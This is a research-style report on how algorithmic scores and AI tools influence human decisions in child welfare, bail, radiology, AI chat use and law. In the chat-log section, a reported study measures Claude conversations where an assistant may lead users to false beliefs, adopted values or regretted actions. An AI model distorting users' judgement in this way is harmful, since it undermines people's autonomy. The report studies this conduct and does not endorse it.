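Staff at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of entering care reaches 18, the screen labels the report a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

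The county later found that a fault had fed the model wrong data, often by returning zero for facts that were on record. Some of the scores workers saw were therefore wrong, though most were right or nearly right. No ethics committee would let researchers deliberately show workers wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done.

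Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the rest. They evidently used other information. Their suspicions were often justified. Investigators opened cases for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label.

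These comparisons assume that the recalculated score indicates danger better than the displayed one, and the investigators' findings support this assumption. Measuring the displayed score's influence requires comparing reports with the same correct score but different displayed scores. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests the display had no influence on decisions about these reports. Yet the share investigated had risen from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, with a sharp jump in the month the tool was introduced.

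At least two explanations would reconcile those results. The tool may have taught workers to pay more attention to family history in every case, including those where the score was wrong. Or the fault may have affected unusual families. A false zero matters only when the true number is higher, so the families with badly understated scores probably had long records that workers could see elsewhere. If so, workers might have investigated even more of these families had they seen the correct scores.

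De-Arteaga and colleagues list conditions that probably helped the workers catch the errors. Workers could still hear the call and search the county's data system, which held the correct history, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might equally have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the original records. People hired after the tool arrived may be worse at catching such errors, but the study could not test this. The next section covers interviews in which workers describe how they used the score.

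Errors in calculating recommended sentences under Maryland's guidelines had a clearer effect. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases with such errors, and Albright reports that the errors changed the sentences judges gave. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that, for violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high.

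### Whether overrides beat the algorithm

Allegheny's workers improved on a faulty score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges improve on a score that works as intended. It covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

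A judge might override the tool because they disagree with it about who is dangerous, or just because they want to release more people. To isolate the first reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 20% of those released miss court or face a new arrest. If releasing the 80% with the lowest scores would have reduced that figure to 17%, the judge's choices raised it by three percentage points.

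The selective labels problem arises here too, because judges had jailed some people the algorithm would have released. Angelova and colleagues addressed it by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their records show how almost all such defendants behave after release. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released all of them.

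On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than at random. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime.

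The estimate depends heavily on the extrapolation. When Angelova and colleagues allowed for the possibility that jailed defendants would all have behaved well or all badly, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several other extrapolation methods gave results similar to their main estimate, which is reassuring. They also assume that preventing misconduct is a judge's only legitimate aim. That is the law in that city, but a similar test in Virginia would count mercy towards a 19-year-old as an error.

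The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the skilled ones reliably, so these data would not support a policy of letting the best decision-makers override the tool and restricting the others. The results also do not show that the tool made the judges worse, because they compare the judges with the algorithm alone and not with the same judges before they had it. In Dane County, by contrast, the judge did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

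### Change over time

A tool's influence can fade, as in Virginia, where judges appeared to use the risk score less as the years passed. A tool can also change how well people work without it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

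In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before their clinics introduced AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI may become less attentive without it.

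The main objection is that other things changed too. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The heavier workload may have left doctors more tired or hurried, and the patients in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas. No centre went without the AI for the whole period, so there is no comparison to show what would have happened otherwise.

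The assisted examinations strengthen this objection. With the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. If the AI normally helps, this suggests that a change in patients or workload affected both kinds of examination. Doctors may still have become less attentive, with the AI making up for only part of the loss.

Even if the AI caused the fall in detection, the endoscopists may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have searched less actively because they had got used to the AI's marks, which might be easier to reverse. A longer study could check whether detection recovers after several weeks without the AI, and could include centres that never adopted it. Until then, the result is weak evidence of lasting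 harm, but it is a good reason for a hospital to keep measuring unassisted performance.

### What chat logs contain

Developers of AI assistants hold records on a much larger scale, but these usually end before the user makes a decision. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, which The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* dates to one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways users might hand over their judgement: forming false beliefs, adopting value judgements that are not their own, and acting against their own values.

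Language models classified the conversations, so researchers did not have to read private exchanges. The models first screened out conversations where the risks were unlikely to arise, such as technical help with code, then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each risk. Anthropic's summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, defines a case as severe when the AI's role is so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the user's autonomous judgement. For example, Claude might draft a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged and later regrets.

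BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and mild cases were far more common than severe ones.

Small classification errors can distort the measured rate of a rare event. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are severe. A classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will also produce about 100 false flags, so the reported rate will be nearly double the true one. Developers check their classifiers against human raters, but privacy limits which conversations the raters can read. In an earlier study, Anthropic used conversations that users had chosen to share, such as by submitting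 feedback or reporting a bug. A classifier that works well on those conversations may work less well on others.

The unit of counting also matters, because a problem can look rarer when measured per message or per conversation than per user. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.03% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the assistant, but that about 0.15% of weekly users sent such messages.

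Sharma and colleagues mainly measured potential effects. A log may contain the confrontational message, but Anthropic cannot tell whether the user sent it, rewrote it or decided against it unless the user returns and says so. Even a user who reports sending it might have written something just as harsh alone. User ratings are not a reliable substitute for this missing information, because affected users at first rated these conversations positively, as The Decoder reports. Ratings fell below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted on Claude's values or drafts, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs remained satisfied.

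The classification may also miss slower influence. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* asked how the researchers would score good advice that gradually weakens a person's habit of deciding for themselves. No single conversation of that kind would look severe, and the commenter thought such conversations might be the majority.

OpenAI's usage research has similar limits. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort messages by purpose. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked the assistant to produce something, and 11% did neither. The first group probably includes a lot of decision support, but the categories don't show what people did with the answers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined logs with surveys and a four-week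 randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 people. The researchers could therefore ask participants about loneliness and dependence, which logs don't record.

Outsiders have had little chance to check such findings. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that AI companies often choose the questions their published analyses address, and that public datasets are skewed towards casual use. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage data.

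An employer can link the conversation to the decision, which a developer usually cannot do. If an official in the fictional benefits office asks a chatbot to draft a refusal letter, the chatbot's log holds the draft and the case file holds the letter that went out. Comparing them shows how much the official changed. It doesn't show whether the official would have refused the claim without the draft, unless they recorded a decision before opening the chatbot.

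### Approving and interrupting agents

AI agents carry out tasks as well as give advice, so their logs come closer to recording decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks permission before certain actions, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

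Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, so a high approval rate need not indicate careless supervision. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where more goes wrong. And people who found the agent unreliable may have given up early, so those who kept using it may have been more trusting from the start.

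Neither figure shows whether supervision works. A log records that a user clicked "approve", but not whether they read the command first. An interruption may stop a dangerous mistake, or it may only add a detail the user forgot to mention. To assess supervision, an organisation could have an expert review a random sample of approved actions and count how many a careful user should have stopped.

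## Interviews, workplace observation and surveys

A case file can show that an official sent a claim for investigation after seeing that an AI tool had flagged it, but it rarely shows whether the official believed the flag, feared a manager or had no time to think. To find out, researchers have to watch people work and ask them about it. These studies are usually small and can't measure how many decisions a tool changed, but they show why the same rate of agreement with a tool can mean different things in different offices.

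### Keen managers and reluctant staff

*Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017) compared web newsrooms and criminal courts through ethnographic fieldwork at several sites. In both, Christin found a gap between the intended and actual effects of algorithms, and called it "decoupling". According to Adensamer and colleagues' summary of the study, managers generally stressed how effective the systems were and how modern they made the organisation. Staff avoided the systems as far as they could and relied on their own judgement.

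Christin describes how staff limited the algorithms' effect through foot-dragging, gaming and open critique. Only open critique is sure to reach management as disagreement. An assessor who asks a director why the office adopted a tool will hear the business case, which may have little to do with how officials use the tool.

Staff may also ignore a tool they don't object to. Early in the pandemic, Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to start consulting a tool that estimates the risk of reconviction within three years of release. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials there and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the main causes were organisational and had little to do with personal distrust of technology. If so, explaining the model to judges would probably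 not have made them use it.

### Agreeing to avoid trouble

The records from Allegheny County's child protection hotline suggested that workers could often avoid being misled by a faulty score. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, 2022) studied how they did this. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline, on two visits within two weeks. A screener takes the call, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the decision.

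Workers knew that an internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode mandatory investigations. They did not know of any official limit, but felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken one. Some said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own judgement. One supervisor said that when the score is high but the allegation is minor, the screener asks whether they have to assign the case, and the supervisor talks it through with them "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

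By then, the two of them presumably want to make the right decision for the child and to have a reason that will satisfy the analytics team. If they assign the case, the county will record it as agreement with the score. The score influenced the decision, since the screener would otherwise have closed the report, but it didn't convince anyone that the child was in danger. This is close to McLaughlin and Spiess's theory that people follow recommendations to avoid blame. Thirteen interviews can show that this happens in Allegheny, but not how often.

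Requiring written reasons had a similar effect. Workers who override a mandatory investigation must explain why in a text box. The tool's designers meant this to encourage reflection and collect feedback, but workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some stopped giving feedback after receiving replies that only explained why the score was right. Workers also believed that they disagreed with the tool less often than before. If overrides fall because workers find explaining them tedious or futile, a manager could easily think that the tool has improved.

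The person who carries out an investigation may also never learn the real reason for it. Caseworkers who visit families do not see the score. One supervisor reported approving some investigations only because of organisational pressure, and finding it hard to explain those decisions to the caseworkers who complained about them.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) combined interviews at the same hotline with records on 39,429 children. The paper estimated that if the tool had decided alone, investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points when workers decided. Workers said they judged the whole situation and allowed for the tool's weaknesses. For example, parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, which can raise the score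 even if the child is safe.

That explanation for the smaller gap is plausible, but the interviews do not prove it. The decisions date from 2016 to 2018, and the county introduced a new version of the tool in November 2018, so workers may have been describing habits they formed with a different model. The fall from 20 to 9 points also compares workers who had the tool with the tool alone, so it does not measure the tool's influence. The gap was only somewhat smaller than in workers' decisions before the tool was introduced.

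The interviews also make workers' mistakes harder to count. The tool predicts events over the next two years, while workers told both research teams that they were deciding whether a child was safe now. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool was better than workers at predicting the outcomes it was trained on. But a worker who closes a high-scoring report may be counted as wrong if a predicted event happens later, even if they correctly judged that the child was safe at the time.

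### Changing the inputs

Allegheny County told workers little about how the model worked because its administrators feared that staff would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. Workers experimented instead, placing informal bets on what a score would be or running the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. One worker was reluctant to enter too many types of allegation if they would raise the score unfairly. Kawakami and colleagues mostly saw attempts to understand the tool, but workers could not experiment much without making the records less accurate.

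Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, found that staff changed an algorithm's inputs to get particular results. They observed 80 team meetings over two years and interviewed 20 staff at a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that provides child welfare services for the state. State rules required the agency to use CANS, a questionnaire with 104 items about a child's needs and strengths. Caseworkers enter the answers, and the algorithm uses them to recommend mental health services and a level of foster care, and to set how much the state pays the foster parents.

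Staff had several reasons to adjust the scores. Good foster homes were scarce and the basic payment was low, so exaggerating a child's needs could bring in enough money to keep a placement going. Some foster parents expected the rate they had received for a previous child and pressed caseworkers to match it. When the algorithm recommended a residential centre that had no room, staff changed the scores to fit an available placement. One consultant described a child who became severely ill around the holidays every year. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the child's scores in advance. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to do this without attracting suspicion.

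Suppose a caseworker decides on a group home and then edits the answers until CANS recommends one. The file will show that the caseworker and the tool agreed, although the tool had no influence on where the child went. It did influence the record of the child's needs, which the next caseworker may take as fact. If the state later trains a model on such records, the model will learn from needs that someone invented to justify a placement chosen because it fit the budget or had an empty bed.

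Comparing scores with written notes can reveal a problem. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena and Sage (2022) compared the two for WARM, a risk assessment that more than 30 American states have adopted, and found that the scores did not match what the same caseworkers had written about family risk. A mismatch alone does not show which of the two is wrong, or whether anyone changed a score on purpose. The questionnaire may have no place for what the caseworker thought important.

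The Wisconsin agency had also built its own tool, 7ei, which staff liked much better. A team discusses a child's case under seven headings, and only one member needs to know the scoring rules, so the others can concentrate on the child. The scores show whether a case is improving over time, which may give staff less reason to manipulate them than a score that sets a payment. But the evidence that 7ei helps families comes from the staff, and the agency had also invested heavily in training and supervision around it.

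### Reasons that come after the decision

A judge can use a risk score to defend a decision that the score did not cause. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023, for an average of 52 minutes each, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. The judges decided whether to release people before trial, typically in about five minutes per case. They cited risk scores that helped to justify their decisions and set aside those that did not. One judge said the score sometimes served as a justification when the judge disagreed with a victim who wanted the defendant locked up.

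Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. Judges who departed from the score said they were doing so "despite" it and gave a brief reason. A reviewer who searched the transcripts for mentions of the tool would conclude that judges used it in nearly every hearing, whether or not it had changed their decisions.

Judges' accounts of their own methods were not always consistent. One judge said that a high score prompted them to look for its causes and decide whether they agreed, but also that, when rushed, they opened the file and went straight to the score. Both statements may be true, but an organisation that heard only the first would think the judge's review was working as a safeguard.

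*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on recordings of child protection teams at work rather than on workers' memories. The researchers transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. A random share of the reports went to teams that could see a risk score from 1 to 20, which they were supposed to check only after forming an initial view.

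If the score matched their view, team members said so and moved on. They found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful, and one called them "useless". If the score contradicted their view, they discounted it, saying that it gave too much weight to a family's history or a parent's drinking, or that the tool lacked information about the family's present circumstances. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and in both the team decided to look into the family.

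Some of these objections were sound, since the tool did ignore the new allegation. But it did so in every case, and nobody in the transcripts criticised a score that supported the team's decision. The tool's limitations therefore cannot fully explain why teams accepted some scores and rejected others. Someone who read only the written reasons for overrides would see sensible criticisms and miss this pattern.

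The transcripts may still understate the score's influence. Teams often guessed the score before looking at it, and one team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision because of the score. A team that expects a high score could change its initial view before seeing it, and no one would count that as a changed decision. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. A score ten points higher could go with odds of investigation anywhere from about 60% lower to 80% higher. The larger trial in the county suggested that teams with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

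### Opening the result and ignoring it

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months, they watched the radiologists work for more than 500 hours and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. One department used an AI tool for lung cancer, another for breast cancer and the third for assessing the age of children's bones. In all three, radiologists made their own judgement before clicking to display the AI's result.

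Only the lung radiologists regularly took the AI's results into account in their final judgement, although a usage log would have shown all three departments using it. Radiologists in the other two departments mostly ignored the results, or sometimes accepted them without much thought.

The tools do not explain the difference, since all three had good published accuracy, often disagreed with the radiologists and gave no reasons. Senior and junior radiologists used them in similar ways, and attitudes to AI were similar too. The radiologists differed in how they dealt with disagreements. A lung scan consists of many thin slices, so a radiologist could zoom in on a spot that the AI had marked, follow it through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare it with earlier scans. One radiologist checked three marks in places he had not flagged, rejected one and added the other two to his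 diagnosis. Mammograms and X-rays offered less scope for these checks.

The lung radiologists were willing to spend extra time checking because they knew how easily they could miss a nodule. An official in the benefits office could check a flag in the same way, but one who saw only a summary of the claim would have to trust the flag or ignore it.

Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure whether the final diagnoses were correct, so the radiologists who ignored the breast and bone tools may have relied on them too little or may have been right to ignore them. Research of this kind is still uncommon. The 2026 review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that most studies evaluate algorithms in isolation rather than how radiologists work with them.

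### Surveys and the limits of self-reports

Surveys reach more people than observation but depend entirely on what people say about themselves. In a national survey of American judges by DeMichele and colleagues (2019), which Esthappan cites, 63% said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, while 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tool's recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% often decide in line with a tool they do not often agree with. Some may be deferring to it, as in Allegheny, while others may reach the same decision independently, as the judge in Dane County often did.

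The best-known survey on language models at work is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), in which Lee, Sarkar and colleagues collected 936 examples of tasks that 319 knowledge workers had done with generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. People may trust the AI more on easy tasks, which also need less thought, so the survey doesn't show that trusting AI makes people think less. It also relied on participants' own reports of their critical thinking, and people who have stopped checking an AI's work may not notice that they have stopped.

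People can underestimate how much a tool influences them. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants called the tool's recommendations unimportant but still shifted towards them. People can also overestimate how much a tool helps them, as the Nigerian health workers in Abaluck and colleagues' study apparently did.

Staff can also be wrong about what a tool does. Kawakami and colleagues compared workers' beliefs with the model's documentation. Workers were right that repeated reports and younger children raised the score. They also thought adding people to a report raised the score, but additional children lowered it. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect, then watched the score rise after adding two.

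Some people don't realise that they are using an algorithm. All the staff Saxena and Guha interviewed recognised the agency's assessments but did not think of them as automated, even though the automated parts regularly frustrated them. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) similarly reports that caseworkers recognised the automated parts of their tools only when researchers explicitly asked them to think in those terms. If an office asks staff "Do you use AI to make decisions?", some who do will therefore probably answer no. Asking about particular forms and screens by name should work better.

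Interview findings also depend on who is interviewed. Saxena and Guha concentrated on experienced staff because most case managers at the agency left within two years. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline workers, found that less experienced workers followed the risk scores more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. This doesn't prove that the scores influenced the less experienced workers more, but it suggests that interviews with long-serving staff could make a tool seem less influential than it is. An office could check its officials' accounts by asking each of them how much the flags affect their decisions, then hiding the flags on a random half of their claims and comparing the decisions made with and without them.

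## Legal tests, court rulings and official investigations

If the cleaner in the fictional benefits office complains about weeks without money, a regulator or court may have to decide whether the official or the tool made the decision. Much of the law on this question goes back to Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article prohibits, with exceptions, decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Regulators and courts have rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an organisation escape the rule by having an official click once. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision by its lack of "meaningful human involvement". But regulators and courts use different tests, which can lead to different conclusions about the same tool.

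### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since rewritten this part of it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from March, sets out what the regulator expects of the person involved. They should:

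- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

The person should meet these criteria in every decision, and the organisation should record how they were involved. Spot checks are therefore not enough, because if staff review one flagged claim in ten, the other nine are solely automated. Entering the data does not count as involvement, nor does designing the system, which happens long before anyone decides a real case. In one of the ICO's examples, an HR manager is meaningfully involved because they review clocking-in records before issuing a warning for lateness. In another, a bank's staff are not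 meaningfully involved because they look at an automated credit limit only if the customer challenges it.

The official in the benefits office has the authority to pay the cleaner, but that is only one of the criteria. An official who has six minutes and reads only the red 74 has not taken the relevant data into account, because the payslip is on page six. If the office pays unflagged claims without anyone opening them, those decisions are probably solely automated too, and the ICO counts both approving and refusing a benefit as legal effects.

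The flag might also be a decision, because the ICO uses that word broadly, for a conclusion that may influence what someone does about a person. If flagged claims wait three weeks before anyone opens them, the tool has delayed the cleaner's payment with no human involvement, and a thorough review afterwards does not undo the delay. An assessor therefore has to look separately at each point where the system changes what happens to a claim.

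The criteria describe whether a person had a real chance to change the outcome. They don't measure how much the system influenced that person, and earlier studies suggest that they are not always a good guide to it. The breast radiologists in Taib and colleagues' experiment were trained, experienced and free to disagree, yet they missed more cancers when the tool had missed them. In Allegheny County, administrators told call screeners little about how the model worked, which would count against the county on training, but the screeners still corrected many of its errors. The training criterion is also hard to reconcile with DWP's practice of not telling employees that a model picked a case. Hiding the model probably protects their judgement better than training on its limitations would, but they can hardly assess the output of a system they don't know about.

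Whether a decision counts as solely automated matters much less since the law changed. The old UK rule prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. The new one generally allows them if the organisation informs people, lets them challenge the result and gives them human review, though stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing this as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An office that fails the test can therefore either improve the official's review or accept that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards, but it cannot lawfully pretend that the review is real.

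The guidance is not yet final, but the underlying law applies in the meantime. ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development, gives "Winter 2026" as the publication date, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report dated 13 November, still describes the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a separate statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected date for the code and says courts will have to take it into account.

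### Material influence in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates a system mainly according to what the supplier built it to do, and the supplier must specify that purpose before anyone uses the system. An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, migration and essential public benefits. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight.

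A supplier can exempt a system on the list if it only does one of four limited kinds of task. The reasoning is that such a system does not materially influence decisions, meaning that it has no impact on their substance and thereby their outcome. European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interprets the exemptions narrowly:

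| Exempt task | Example that could qualify | Example that would not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Providing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones, for proper human review | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
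| A preparatory task | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome for a particular case |

Most decision support would have to rely on the last exemption, for preparatory tasks, since suppliers like to describe a score as one more piece of information for the official. The Commission rejects this description because a preparatory task organises material before the assessment, as an index or a search tool does. A recommendation about a particular claim already assesses that claim, so the Commission treats its role as decisive even if an official assesses the claim again afterwards.

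Adding an official does not exempt the system either. A tool for judging who gets a benefit has that purpose whether or not an official signs the result. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be circular to exclude a system from that category because it has human oversight. The official's role matters only as evidence of the tool's task. If the tool checks a decision letter for contradictions after an official has finished the decision, that order helps to show that the tool is improving completed work.

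The benefits office's tool would fail for another reason, which is that the exemptions never apply to systems that profile people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability, behaviour or economic situation, and a fraud score for the cleaner does this. The supplier also could not split the tool into separate modules that extract earnings, compare them and display the result, and then claim an exemption for each, because the Commission assesses the modules together if their combined output materially influences individual decisions.

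A tool's legal classification can differ from its measured influence. The risk tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored had almost no influence on sentences, but in the EU its purpose could still make it high-risk. Conversely, a tool that the Commission's own example would treat as preparatory can change a decision. Suppose a reference tool shows the official the rules on undeclared earnings but omits the rule that wages count for the month of the work. The official may send the cleaner for investigation because of that omission. A regulator can classify a tool by its purpose before anyone is harmed, but this cannot replace checking how the tool affects decisions once it is in use.

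The Commission's text still appears to be a draft, and the Commission publishes it as one. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that even a final version would not bind the courts, because the EU's Court of Justice has final authority. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules themselves. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028.

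### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice had already dealt with a case in which one organisation calculated a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its scoring in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

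In December 2023 the court ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could then ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. Treating the score as the decision gives SCHUFA that duty.

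The court did not specify how much a decision must depend on a score to "draw strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. That finding is an agreement rate, so it does not show that the score caused the refusals. To show that its staff do not draw strongly on a score, a company would need evidence of what they decide without it, or at least of cases in which other information led them to a different result.

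German authorities have since applied the idea further. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

California has two relevant sets of rules, with very different thresholds for when they apply. The first, from the state's privacy regulator, covers businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. A decision falls outside these rules if a person involved in it knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft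 also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human decision, but the regulator dropped that wording after businesses objected. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The employment rules of California's Civil Rights Council, in effect since October 2025, are broader. They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one. An applicant can therefore challenge a résumé-ranking tool as discriminatory even when the tool falls outside the state's privacy rules because a recruiter properly reviews its output.

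| Test | What brings a tool within it | Can proper human review take it out? |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | Yes |
| EU GDPR after SCHUFA | A score on which someone else draws strongly | Yes, if the reviewer does not draw strongly on the score |
| EU AI Act | A purpose on the high-risk list, unless exempt | No |
| California privacy rules | Replacing or substantially replacing a human decision | Yes |
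| California employment rules | Making or facilitating a decision | No |

An organisation that works in several jurisdictions should therefore record the facts that each legal test depends on, rather than a single answer to "Is this decision automated?". These facts include what the tool is for, what staff see, how long they have to decide and how often they depart from the tool's output.

### Uber's driver accounts

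On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software cut drivers off from work between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 drivers in France. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

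Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's systems checked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare or trips that a driver accepted without meaning to complete. The systems also monitored customer ratings. A detour can have an innocent cause, such as a closed road, but the authority found that the systems blocked accounts without anyone considering such explanations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the blocks, which were temporary for suspected fraud and either temporary or permanent for low ratings.

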